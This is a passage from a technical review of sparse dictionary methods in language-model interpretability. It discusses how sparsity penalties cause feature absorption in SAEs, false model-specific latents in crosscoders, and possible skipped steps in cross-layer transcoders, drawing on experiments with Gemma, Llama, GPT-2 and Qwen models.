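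Results from crosscoders fit this calculation. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, summed the decoder lengths but noted that taking the length of the joined decoders gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active latents across the whole model. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, used crosscoders to compare two models instead of several layers. They report that summing the lengths produces latents that write to only one of the models, and that joining the decoders does not. These experiments don't address skipped steps, but they show that the choice of norm affects how widely latents write. Lange and colleagues consider summing the lengths the most promising remedy.

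CLTs for language models use their extra decoders heavily. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined two open CLTs, one for the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B and one for the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B. For each latent, they measured the fraction of its decoder norm that went to layers after the one it reads. This fraction was generally above 0.8 for latents that did not resemble a single neuron of the model, and around 0.5 for a distinct group of late-layer latents that did. The high values would be expected if early latents were taking over later computations, but also if many of the model's features really do involve several layers. A latent that reads early also has many later layers to write to in any case.

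### TopK

TopK has no penalty on decoder length, so once a latent is among the $k$ selected, it can write to every later layer without any added penalty. Whether this makes skipping a step worthwhile depends on how the latents are selected. Neuronpedia describes two versions for CLTs, one that selects the top $k$ latents in each layer and one that selects from all layers together.

When each layer has its own limit on active latents, leaving the second layer's latents inactive doesn't let any other layer use more. Using first-layer latents instead may even increase the error if the first layer's limit is already tight. When the layers share one limit, each later latent that becomes unnecessary allows another to be active, which can reduce the error elsewhere. The pressure to skip steps should therefore be stronger with a shared limit.

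In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. Both CLTs had 360 active latents per token. One had ten in every layer, while the other selected the 360 highest-scoring latents across all layers. The score was a latent's activation times the norm of its concatenated decoder vector, which tends to favour latents in early layers because they have more decoders.

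With the shared limit, the third layer averaged 13.8 active latents, although the early layers are easy to reconstruct. The last layer averaged only 0.90, and earlier latents helped reconstruct the last layers. Zhuo and colleagues connect both observations to how little the sparsity constraint discourages writing from early layers. Unlike in the toy network, however, the latents did not collapse into the first layer. The average number of active latents peaked at 14.4 in layer 16, and from layer 5 to layer 27 it had a correlation of 0.85 with how hard each layer was to reconstruct.

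The shared limit also improved the usual measures. Unexplained variance fell from 27.6% to 27.1%, and the replacement score rose from 0.577 to 0.617. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt through latents and not through reconstruction errors. However, skipping a step does not worsen either measure. The toy CLT skipped a step but had no reconstruction error, so its circuits would have a perfect replacement score.

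### Features that several layers build together

CLTs merge layers by design, because a model may build one feature over several layers, which is called cross-layer superposition. Lindsey and colleagues proposed that this could happen naturally, since every layer adds its output to the same residual stream. Two successive MLPs are therefore almost parallel branches, except that the second also receives the first's output. If a model has more layers than its computation needs steps, it could split one step across several layers.

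Describing such a feature separately at every layer makes a circuit needlessly complicated. Lindsey and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which two features are present throughout five layers and the MLPs of two successive layers combine them into a third. Separate SAEs would need 13 latents to cover all the layers, while an ideal crosscoder would need three. In Ameisen and colleagues' comparison, the average path length from the prompt to the output was 2.3 with a CLT and 3.7 with PLTs. A shorter path has fewer links, so a latent missing from the dictionary is less likely to break it. Lindsey and colleagues had already warned that the resulting causal description probably differs from how the model computes its output.

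Lange and colleagues distinguish cross-layer superposition, where layers add to the same feature without using each other's results, from a multi-step circuit, where a later layer uses something an earlier layer has computed. For example, suppose two layers both read $x$ and each writes $\text{ReLU}(x)/2$ in the same direction. A single latent that reads $x$ and writes to both layers describes this correctly. The same kind of latent is wrong for the toy network, because the second layer uses $e$ through $h$.

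Their simplest check is to compare the directions in which the two layers write. If the earlier layer writes in a direction nearly perpendicular to the later layer's output, as in the toy network, it has computed a separate intermediate feature. A more decisive test is to stop the later layer from receiving the earlier layer's contribution to the supposed feature. The later layer would still write its half in the $\text{ReLU}(x)/2$ example, but $i$ would disappear in the toy network. Removing a neuron from the later layer would not distinguish the two cases, because it damages the output in both.

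Amplification, in which one layer produces a feature and a later layer reads it and writes more of it, is harder to classify. Both layers write in the same direction, which suggests cross-layer superposition, but breaking the link between them stops the amplification, which suggests two steps. The chain of Copenhagen latents in Ameisen and colleagues' PLTs may be an example. Lindsey and colleagues also found that many crosscoder latents grow gradually over several layers, and they note that either explanation could account for this.

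In the same crosscoders, the decoder directions of most latents drifted substantially from layer to layer, even where the latent remained strong. So a change of direction is weak evidence of a new step in a language model. Breaking the link gives better evidence, but is much harder when the intermediate feature shares its dimensions with many others.

### Objections to the toy network

The CLT had 32 latents in its first layer and only 16 possible inputs, so it could memorise every input using half of those latents. Lange and colleagues accept that lookup tables may be infeasible for larger problems, which could force a CLT to represent the intermediate steps. If the function required ten XORs to hold instead of two, a table with one latent for each true input would need 1,024 latents, while a two-step circuit like the toy network's would need only 21 neurons.

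More generally, one can object that shallow networks usually need many more neurons than deep ones to compute the same thing. Lange and colleagues reply that the extra decoders incur almost no penalty. Their reply is stronger if one adds that a table with 1,024 entries still has only one active latent at a time, so its size does not raise the sparsity penalty. A CLT could also memorise only common phrases, skipping steps for those and using the proper steps for other inputs.

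The toy network cannot show how often this happens in practice. Lange and colleagues found that CLTs for GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B relied heavily on early layers, but they call this evidence indirect because nobody knows the models' true circuits.

Another objection is that a single layer could have computed this function anyway, so the CLT's description may be as good as the network's own. Four neurons are enough, one for each true case:

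$$i = \sum_{s,t \,\in\, \{1,-1\}} \text{ReLU}\big(s(a-b) + t(c-d) - 3\big).$$

Lange and colleagues answer that a CLT's purpose is to explain how the model solved the task, so perfectly reconstructing the model's activity is not enough. Their network has two steps, so no one-step circuit can be faithful to it. They are right if faithfulness concerns the mechanism. The formula shows why testing more inputs might not help. It matches the two-layer network on every input with values between $-1$ and 1, including all the fractions absent from both transcoders' training data. Within that range, only changing the intermediate values, for example by setting $e$ to 0, can distinguish the formula from the network.

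## Language models: absorbed features and falsely model-specific features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, but some properties of its input are easy to check, such as the first letter of a word. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues used this to uncover feature absorption, in which a latent for a general concept fails to fire on some inputs because a more specific latent represents the concept there instead. When a model and its fine-tuned version share a dictionary, concepts that both models contain can look new in the fine-tuned one. Researchers have traced this second error to the sparsity term.

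### The missing "short"

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) gave Gemma-2-2B a few words with their first letters, then asked it for the first letter of another word. They recorded the model's activations at that last word and, for each letter, trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses all of the recorded activations. They then looked for the SAE latent that best matched each probe. Most of the SAEs came from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open collection, and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

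No SAE had latents that detected first letters as well as the probes did. At a low L0, the latents rarely fired on words that didn't start with the letter, but they missed many that did. Raising the L0 reduced the misses but made the latents fire on many wrong words. The best balance was at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, though it differed between letters. Both ranges are well below the L0 of around 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later found best in probing experiments on the same model.

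In one layer 3 SAE, latent 6510 seemed to detect words starting with S. It did not activate on "short", although the probe detected the S and the model could spell the word. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", activated instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it activated about five times as strongly. It therefore contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510 normally would.

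Setting latent 1085 to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, and no other latent had a comparable effect. The effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the latent before setting it to zero. So the model uses the probe's direction to spell "short", but a circuit traced on the word would have no node for "starts with S".

### How common absorption is

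To count such cases automatically, Chanin and colleagues first found the main latents for each letter. Some letters had more than one, such as separate latents for uppercase and lowercase L. A word counted as absorbed if it met three conditions:

- The probe recognised the letter, but none of the main latents fired.
- The latent with the largest effect on the model's answer was ahead of the next by at least 1 on the model's scoring scale.
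- That latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classified correctly. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of open ones and their own L1 and TopK SAEs for smaller models. Absorption was more common in SAEs with a lower L0 or more latents.

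The rate is probably an underestimate because it leaves out words where the main latent fires weakly or several latents share its function. The metric also can't detect absorption after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then, attention has moved the spelling information to the end of the prompt, so changing the latents at the word has little effect.

Later benchmarks loosened the definition of absorption. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes full absorption, where the main latents are inactive and another latent supplies at least 40% of the activity along the probe's direction, from a mean score that includes partial cases. It also extends the test from letters to families of concepts.

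The trend with L0 suggests that sparsity pressure causes absorption, but it is less direct evidence than an experiment that removes the pressure. Researchers also can't raise L0 until absorption goes away, because the latents then start firing on the wrong words.

### Why absorption lowers the loss

Let $f_1$ stand for "starts with S" and $f_2$ for "short", with perpendicular directions of unit length. $f_2$ never occurs without $f_1$. If each feature has its own latent, both latents fire on "short". In an absorbing dictionary, the latent for $f_1$ doesn't fire on "short", and the other latent points along $f_1 + f_2$, so it reproduces the activity on its own. This lowers the L1 penalty on "short" from 2 to about 1.41 and L0 from 2 to 1, the same reductions as with the merged latent described earlier.

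Unlike learning that merged latent, absorption needs no spare latent in the dictionary, because the specific feature never occurs alone. Absorption can therefore occur even in a dictionary with exactly one latent per true feature.

Training can also reach absorption gradually. Chanin and colleagues describe a range of dictionaries with encoder directions $f_1 - \delta f_2$ and $f_2$, and decoder directions $f_1$ and $f_2 + \delta f_1$. The correct dictionary has $\delta = 0$, and full absorption has $\delta = 1$. Every value in between also reconstructs the input perfectly. In their proof the decoder lengths can vary, so the cost on "short" falls from 2 to 1. With unit-length decoders, it is

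$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2},$$

which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41. Each small step away from the correct dictionary lowers the loss.

### Toy models of absorption

The post *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* tests this with four perpendicular features and an SAE with four latents. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered them all. When a specific feature could occur only with a general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific feature's latent. The table shows how strongly the two latents fired when both features were present at strength 1.

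| Relation between the features | General latent | Specific latent |
|---|---|---|
| Specific feature occurs only with the general one | 0 | 1.42 |
| Same, but the general feature varies in strength | 0.20 | 1.37 |
| Specific feature occurs alone 5% of the time, weaker penalty | 0.61 | 1.07 |
| Specific feature occurs alone 5% of the time, penalty four times as strong | 0 | 1.40 |

In the second case, a merged latent can't adjust the strengths of the two features separately, so the general latent fires weakly as a correction. The general latent stopped firing when the general feature's strength fell to 0.75.

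The last two cases differ only in the weight of the L1 penalty, so comparing them gives direct evidence of the penalty's effect. The stronger penalty turned partial absorption into full absorption, even though this made reconstruction worse. When the specific feature occurred alone, the merged latent fired at 0.70, reproducing about half of that feature and wrongly adding about half of the general one.

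Chanin and colleagues also found absorption with BatchTopK, which has no L1 penalty. Their data had 12 features, of which about 2.14 were active on average, but BatchTopK allowed an average of only 2 active latents. The correct dictionary therefore could not fully reconstruct the data. Absorption lowers the average number of latents needed to about 1.90, within the limit. With a limit above 2.14, the correct and absorbed dictionaries could both reconstruct the data perfectly, and absorption would no longer lower the loss. A language model's SAE is unlikely to reach that point, because it never has enough latents or a high enough L0 to reconstruct everything.

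### Tied weights

Absorption requires the encoder and decoder to differ. The general latent's encoder has to subtract the "short" direction so that the latent does not activate on that word, while its decoder still has to write only the "starts with S" direction. Tying the weights rules this out because each latent then uses the same direction for reading and writing.

In the toy models, tied weights removed absorption completely. They also removed it when ten features shared nine dimensions, but reconstruction was then imperfect. The post did not test tied weights on a language model. In the comments, one reader objected that SAEs with tied weights are much less sparse on real problems. The author replied that sparsity obtained through absorption is not worth having, since some of the model's features may not be sparse at all.

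### Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs keep the sparsity limit but change the reconstruction term. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train nested dictionaries of increasing size inside a single SAE. Apart from a term for reviving dead latents, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2,$$

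where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone. The early latents have to reconstruct the input without help from the later ones, which encourages them to represent general features.

The "short" example shows why this discourages absorption. If the smallest dictionary contains only the general latent, and that latent does not fire on "short", the squared error of that dictionary rises from 1 to 2. With an L1 penalty of weight $\lambda$, full absorption reduces the penalty on the same input by about $0.59\lambda$, so it lowers the loss only if $\lambda$ is above 1.7. In an ordinary SAE, absorption lowers the loss at any positive $\lambda$. A weight of 1.7 would shrink a latent of strength 1 by 0.85.

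Bussmann and colleagues found an example of absorption in a small model trained on children's stories. A 300-latent SAE had a latent for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a 1,000-latent SAE, "Lily" had its own latent, and the latent for female words no longer fired on it.

On Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 40, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption than other SAEs but explained slightly less variance. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark suite for SAEs, likewise reports that Matryoshka SAEs separate features much better, with slightly worse reconstruction. As they grew, Matryoshka SAEs tended to hold steady or improve on practical tasks, while ordinary SAEs often got worse.

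The 2026 results are more mixed. In the SynthSAEBench experiments, Matryoshka SAEs learned the best latents overall but did worse at a low L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute this to dead latents. Adding a loss term for each nested dictionary reduced the number of dead latents but did not eliminate them. In Korznikov and colleagues' language model with known neurons, Matryoshka dictionaries matched the true directions less well than TopK dictionaries. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nested training does not guarantee that SAEs learn the same features across training runs or sparsity levels.

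Nested training may also cause feature hedging, because its smallest dictionaries have too few latents. Suppose the general feature occurs alone on 20% of inputs and both features occur together on 5%, as in the toy models. If the smallest dictionary has one latent and no bias, its error is lowest when that latent tilts 13 degrees toward the specific feature. Adding a second, full-sized dictionary with equal weight in the loss would reduce the tilt to about 7 degrees. Bussmann and colleagues saw small overlaps between latents in their own toy model but did not test whether hedging caused them.

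Another possible cost is the loss of specific features. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for the case where one general latent replaces several specific ones, such as a "fruit" latent replacing "apple" and "banana". Suppose $k$ specific concepts are active at once, and each adds a component of length $\alpha$ to a direction they all share. Separate latents cost $\lambda k$ under an L0 penalty, while a single general latent costs $\lambda$ plus an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The general latent is therefore cheaper when

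$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

For two active concepts, the threshold is $2\alpha^2$. Zhang and colleagues argue that a Matryoshka SAE lowers it to $\alpha^2$, because the general latent is already present and each specific latent must improve reconstruction enough to offset its own sparsity penalty. Their synthetic results matched this. Nested training may therefore protect the general concept while making it easier to lose what distinguishes the specific ones. For language models this is still a prediction, since their tests on Pythia-160M examined already trained SAEs and did not vary the penalty.

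The improvement from Matryoshka training shows that absorption depends on both the reconstruction and sparsity terms of the objective. It also shows that researchers can reduce absorption without giving up sparsity, although this doesn't mean that sparsity was harmless.

### Concepts that look unique to one model

Crosscoders provide a more direct test of the penalty. Researchers use them to find out what fine-tuning changes, for example when it turns a base model, trained only to predict text, into a chat model. A crosscoder encodes the activity of both models into one set of latents, and each latent has a separate decoder vector for each model. If a latent's decoder vector for the base model is almost zero, the latent appears to represent something that only the chat model contains.

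The usual measure compares the lengths of the two decoder vectors:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d^{\text{chat}} \rVert - \lVert d^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\max(\lVert d^{\text{chat}} \rVert, \lVert d^{\text{base}} \rVert)}\right).$$

This value is 0.5 when the two decoder lengths are equal and 1 when the base decoder is zero. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) call a latent chat-only if the value is at least 0.9. They identify two ways the L1 penalty can produce such latents for concepts that both models contain. The penalty on each latent is its activation times the sum of its two decoder lengths.

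The first error is complete shrinkage, in which the penalty reduces a latent's base decoder to zero. This can happen when a concept is weaker in the base model than in the chat model. Suppose the concept has a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model, and the penalty weight is 0.4. With squared reconstruction error, the penalty lowers each contribution by 0.2, leaving 0.8 in the chat model and nothing in the base model. The latent then looks chat-only, and the base model's share of the concept becomes part of the reconstruction error.

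The second error is latent decoupling, where the crosscoder represents a shared concept with separate latents for the two models. A shared latent with two decoders of length 1 adds 2 to the L1 penalty when it activates at strength 1. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent together also add 2 and give the same reconstruction, so the L1 penalty neither favours nor discourages this error. An L0 penalty discourages it, because the shared latent counts once and the separate latents count twice.

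The tie arises because the penalty sums the decoder lengths. If it used the length of the joined decoder vector instead, the penalty on the shared latent would be only 1.41. For cross-layer transcoders, Lange and colleagues favour summing the lengths, so that the penalty is larger for latents that write to several layers. But in a crosscoder, the same sum removes the advantage of representing a shared concept once.

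### Testing chat-only latents

To check whether a chat-only latent is also present in the base model, Minder and colleagues find the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activity $h^{\text{base}}$:

$$\beta^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \lVert \beta f(x_i)\, d^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i) \rVert_2^2.$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the latent's activation on input $x_i$. They do the same for the chat model and divide the first result by the second. A ratio near 0 means the latent really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. They call this test Latent Scaling.

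To tell the two errors apart, they repeat the test separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base model's activity and on the part it fails to reconstruct. After complete shrinkage, the concept should appear in the part that isn't reconstructed. After latent decoupling, it should appear in the reconstruction, because other latents represent it.

The main experiment compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at layer 13. Minder and colleagues trained one crosscoder with the L1 penalty and another with BatchTopK. Both used the same data and had 73,728 latents and an L0 of about 100. They repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models. In the table, a chat-only latent (or its equivalent for other kinds of fine-tuning) counts as false if its ratio exceeds 0.6.

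| Fine-tuned model | Apparently unique, L1 | False, L1 | Apparently unique, BatchTopK | False, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | None |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | None |

Labelling fewer latents does not fully explain this result for BatchTopK. When Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 latents with the highest $\Delta$ from the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma's chat model, 301 had ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 of the chat-only latents under L1.

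The L1 crosscoder also showed direct evidence of decoupling. It had 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents with nearly the same direction. In some pairs, the two latents fired together, as expected if the crosscoder had split a shared concept. But in about 60% of the pairs, they mainly fired in different contexts, so the two models may represent some concepts in the same way but use them differently.

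This is stronger evidence about cause than the trend in absorption rates, because the error almost disappeared when the researchers replaced the penalty. The comparison was not perfectly controlled. The two crosscoders started with different decoder lengths, and the BatchTopK version explained more of the variance (87.6%, compared with about 84%). But the result held across five pairs of models, and such a large change is hard to attribute to such a small difference in reconstruction.

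### Do the latents explain the chat model's behaviour?

Minder and colleagues also tested whether chat-only latents affect the chat model's behavior. They added latents to the base model's activations, passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own. With either crosscoder, adding all latents closed 78% of the gap over nine tokens near the start of the response.

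The crosscoders differed in which latents closed the gap. Under BatchTopK, the half of the 3,176 latents with the highest $\Delta$ closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed only 6%. Under L1, the half with the highest $\Delta$ did no better than the other half. When Minder and colleagues ranked the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead, the top half did almost as well as the best BatchTopK latents. So the L1 crosscoder had learned many of the important differences, but the decoder lengths did not show which latents represented them.

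Over full responses, the reconstruction errors of both crosscoders contained at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour as their latents did.

BatchTopK has its own bias, toward shared latents. A latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model has a total benefit of 1.2, so BatchTopK selects it over one that lowers the error by 1.0 in a single model. When Minder and colleagues selected latents separately for each model to remove this bias, they got more chat-only latents, but the additional ones were more affected by decoupling.

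The bias may still hide real differences. For the medical model, the BatchTopK crosscoder had no latents with a $\Delta$ of at least 0.9, but 13 of its latents had ratios below 0.2. Researchers who looked only at decoder lengths would have concluded that fine-tuning had added nothing.

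## Language models: two kinds of transcoder, two different circuits

Minder and colleagues could check their crosscoders against the base model's activity. A skipped step is harder to detect because it concerns how one piece of activity leads to another. So after studying a toy network, Lange and colleagues applied two kinds of transcoder to the same language models and compared the results. Latents in per-layer transcoders (PLTs) can't write to later layers, so if sparsity penalties lead cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) to skip steps, PLT circuits should show more of the computation in later layers. They found this pattern in two models and give a worked example in which the two tools led to different explanations. They call the evidence preliminary.

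### Active latents by layer in GPT-2 small

The first comparison used GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from OpenAI. Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on its activity over 100 million tokens of web text, with about 10,000 JumpReLU latents per layer. They aimed for an average of 12 to 15 active latents per layer. Researchers often train PLTs one layer at a time, but Lange and colleagues trained all the layers together on a summed loss, as in a CLT, so the PLTs could also use more latents in some layers than in others if those layers needed them.

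The PLTs had a similar number of active latents (L0) in every layer. In the CLT, the first layer had far more active latents than later layers, often over three times as many, and the last layers had especially few.

This is the best-controlled language-model comparison, and it makes the cross-layer decoders the likely cause of the difference. But those decoders would favour early latents even in a CLT that skipped no steps, because a latent in layer 0 can improve the reconstruction of all 12 layers. If it lowers the error by 0.1 in each, the total reduction is 1.2, and a latent in the last layer would have to lower that layer's error by 1.2 to match it. An early latent would be appropriate for a feature that the model really does build up over many layers.

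The difference is also much smaller than in the toy network, where the second layer had no active latents. If layer 0 had three times as many active latents as each of the other 11 layers, it would still have only about a fifth (3/14) of the total.

### Do other CLTs show the same pattern?

Other teams have found different patterns across layers. In a report on Neuronpedia by researchers from several laboratories, the number of active latents generally rose through the model, then dropped sharply in the final few layers. Zhuo and colleagues found that the number peaked in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B with both JumpReLU and TopK. So the shortage of latents in the last layers seems to be common, while the large excess in layer 0 may depend on the model or the training method.

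Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained CLTs on the image half of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It divides an image into patches and carries one vector per patch through 12 layers, along with a summary vector for the whole image. For each pair of layers, they measured how much of the later layer's reconstruction came from latents that read at the earlier one:

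$$C_{i \to j} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\langle c_{i \to j},\, \hat{y}_j \rangle}{\lVert \hat{y}_j \rVert^2}\right],$$

where $\hat{y}_j$ is the reconstruction of layer $j$ and $c_{i \to j}$ is the part written by layer $i$'s latents. For a given $j$, the scores add up to 1. In the toy network, early latents supplied everything the second layer wrote, so the score from layer 1 to layer 2 would be 1. For the image patches, each layer's own latents supplied most of its reconstruction. Only the summary vector drew heavily on many earlier layers.

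CLTs therefore don't always move later work into early latents. But the TopK versions here were under little pressure to do so, because each layer had a separate limit of 128 active latents per token, roughly ten times as many as in the GPT-2 experiment.

### Contributions to the output in Gemma 2 2B

The second comparison used Gemma 2 2B and attribution graphs, the circuits that researchers trace on single prompts. Lange and colleagues asked how much of the support for the model's most likely next token came from latents in early layers. They added up the positive edge weights:

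$$C(n) = \frac{\sum_{l \le n} \sum_{e \in E_l} w_e}{\sum_{l} \sum_{e \in E_l} w_e},$$

where $E_l$ contains the positive edges from latents in layer $l$, and $w_e$ is the weight of an edge. With PLTs, this share grew roughly in a straight line from the first layer to the last, so all layers contributed about equally. With the CLT, nearly all of the contribution came from layers 0 and 1.

The prompts were an equal mix of memorised texts, sentences written for the experiment, and sentences from the internet. Lange and colleagues report 60 prompts in the text but 45 in the figure caption. The difference between the PLT and CLT results is too large to depend on 15 prompts, but the choice of dictionaries matters more. The PLTs came from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, while Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski released the CLT. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, whereas an open CLT for this model that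 Shabalin and Piotrowski examined, apparently from the same source as the one used here, uses a plain ReLU. Unlike the GPT-2 experiment, the comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of cross-layer decoders.

The measure also assigns a CLT latent's whole contribution to the layer it reads from, regardless of which layers it writes to. If seven layers each add an equal amount of one feature, PLTs would represent it with seven latents, each providing a seventh of the contribution, and the curve would rise steadily. A CLT could represent it with a single latent in the first of those layers, and the curve would jump there. The CLT would not have skipped a step, because all seven layers add to the same feature. Ameisen and colleagues' Copenhagen latents followed this pattern.

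Leaving out negative edges can also exaggerate the share of early layers. Two early latents that contribute 5 and $-4.9$ count as 5 in this measure, although together they add only 0.1. Some early latents in the CLT also fire on almost every input and act much like a constant added to the output, so a large contribution from them is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer on a particular prompt.

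Still, it would be surprising if a 26-layer model did nearly all the computation behind its answers in its first two MLP layers, so the profile is a good reason to suspect this CLT. The sparsity penalty may not be the only cause, though. *fmxcoders* reports that the latents of crosscoders, a related tool, mostly responded to one or two layers, even though their decoders were spread evenly across all of them. Those latents tended to detect surface patterns such as digits. The paper attributes this partly to unconstrained cross-layer parameters.

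### The MIT licence

Gemma 2 2B has memorised the MIT licence, a short software licence that appears in many code repositories. Lange and colleagues traced how the model predicts " sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or".

In the PLT graph, two groups of late latents at the word "or" together raise the probability of " sell" to almost 100%. One group promotes forms of "sell", such as "sold", "selling" and "sale". The other fires on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them, such as "edit", "build" and "bake". The latents for present-tense verbs get their input from the verbs already in the list and from latents for software and legal text. The latents for "sell" depend on latents for the "and/or" construction and on latents for software licences. A few direct connections from words specific to the MIT licence may represent memorisation. On this account, the model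 uses general knowledge of grammar and context, with a small memorised correction.

The CLT graph also contains a latent for forms of "sell" and another that fires on every comma in the licence's list of verbs. But these connect mostly to latents in layers 0 and 1, which either identify single tokens or fire on almost everything. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to the present-tense latents in the CLT's circuits for this prompt. According to the CLT graph, the model recognises the words of the licence and recalls what comes next.

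If the model uses general grammar, it should handle a licence it has never seen, whereas pure recall would not help it there.

To check whether the present-tense latents were general, Lange and colleagues had a language model write 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 controls. The latents fired at the expected place in 11 of the 20 lists and in none of the controls. This difference is far too large to be chance, so the latents do detect something like present-tense verbs in lists. But they missed the other nine lists, so they don't detect every case.

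Steering the two latents changed the prediction from " sell" to " selling". Lange and colleagues also wrote an imaginary licence with a similar list of verbs. The same latents fired on it, and steering them again shifted the model toward forms such as "publishing" and "printing". They argue that the CLT could reasonably include these latents in its memory of the licence only if the latents were specific to that licence, and these tests show that they are not.

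### A skipped step or an ordinary miss?

One reader objected that the CLT may simply have missed a feature in this case. Lange replied that the omission was no accident, because the sparsity loss favors CLTs that miss features in the middle of the model. He added that the team was working on more examples. But every dictionary misses features, so a single omission can't show whether the penalty was responsible.

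There are two ways the CLT could lack this feature, and the difference is measurable. Let $m$ be the true MLP output in one of the late layers, $\hat{m}$ the CLT's reconstruction of it, and $d$ the direction in which the present-tense latent writes. The amount of this feature in the output splits into two parts:

$$m \cdot d = \hat{m} \cdot d + (m - \hat{m}) \cdot d.$$

If the first part is large, the CLT reproduces the feature's effect using other latents, and early latents may have taken over the step. If the second part is large, the CLT does not reproduce the effect, and the missing effect is part of the error that researchers add back when they trace a graph. Minder and colleagues used a similar split to distinguish two kinds of error in crosscoders, but Lange and colleagues did not report one here.

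The CLT may well have simply failed here. Lange mentions that CLTs do badly on memorised sequences, which puzzles the team because those sequences should be the simplest. This fits poorly with the CLT containing an accurate lookup table for the licence. The Neuronpedia report adds that errors in attribution graphs are often prominent enough to prevent researchers from tracing the important circuits.

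Running the CLT on the 11 lists where the PLT latents fired would also help. A CLT latent that fired on ordinary lists of verbs but not on the licence would be good evidence that a memorised phrase had replaced a general step. If the CLT had no such latent, a lack of room in the dictionary would be just as likely an explanation.

A feature can also be missed when people or language models label the graph. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a language model to describe PLT latents and sort them into groups. On about 200 addition problems, only 12 of 1,885 groups had names that referred to a mechanism of arithmetic. Most names referred to digits or other symbols in the prompt, yet the groups scored well on standard interpretability tests.

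### Could the PLT be wrong?

Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have memorised the licence, in which case the CLT is right and some of the steps in the PLT's circuit don't exist in the model. For example, suppose a late MLP layer detects the licence and writes one memorised vector that promotes " sell". The word is both a form of "sell" and a present-tense verb, and the PLT already has latents for both groups because they are needed for other text. The sum of these latents may reproduce the memorised vector well. A graph of the PLT would then show two general mechanisms combining where the model has only one memorised response.

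A sparsity penalty would discourage this, because one latent reserved for the licence would incur a smaller penalty than two general ones. Having too few latents to reserve one for every memorised phrase would create the pressure toward the wrong answer.

PLTs are partly protected against such errors because each has to reproduce its own layer's output from that layer's input. If the present-tense latents fire strongly and the reconstruction is good, the late layers probably do write something in that direction. It is unclear whether they do so in response to a list of verbs or to the licence.

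PLTs do find sensible steps in a better understood task. Patel and colleagues ran Gemma 2 2B on 100 prompts such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and built a graph for each using the Gemma Scope PLTs. To answer in two steps, the model would first recall Texas and then its capital, Austin. Their automatic procedure found a group of latents for the intermediate state or country in 97 of the 100 graphs. In two of the other three, it missed latents that were present. Setting the intermediate group to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling the group raised it.

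Finding Texas in the graph is weak evidence by itself. The latent that Patel and colleagues label "Texas" also fires on Texan place names, so it might be active on "Dallas" whether or not the model needed it. The interventions make the step more likely to be real. Patel and colleagues did not test a CLT on these prompts, so we can't tell from their result whether one would have skipped the state. But the Neuronpedia report gives this same two-step path as an example of what attribution graphs can reveal, and Anthropic's original graphs used CLTs. Evidently a CLT doesn't always skip the step, even when it could store the answer for each city directly.

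### What steering can show

The steering results for the licence are weaker evidence than they seem. The two present-tense latents are in layers 22 and 25, and layer 25 is the last of the model's 26 layers. Changing a latent there by an amount $\delta$ adds $\delta d$ to the final vector. Ignoring the last normalisation, this changes the model's preference for " sell" over " selling" by

$$\delta\, d \cdot (u_{\text{sell}} - u_{\text{selling}}),$$

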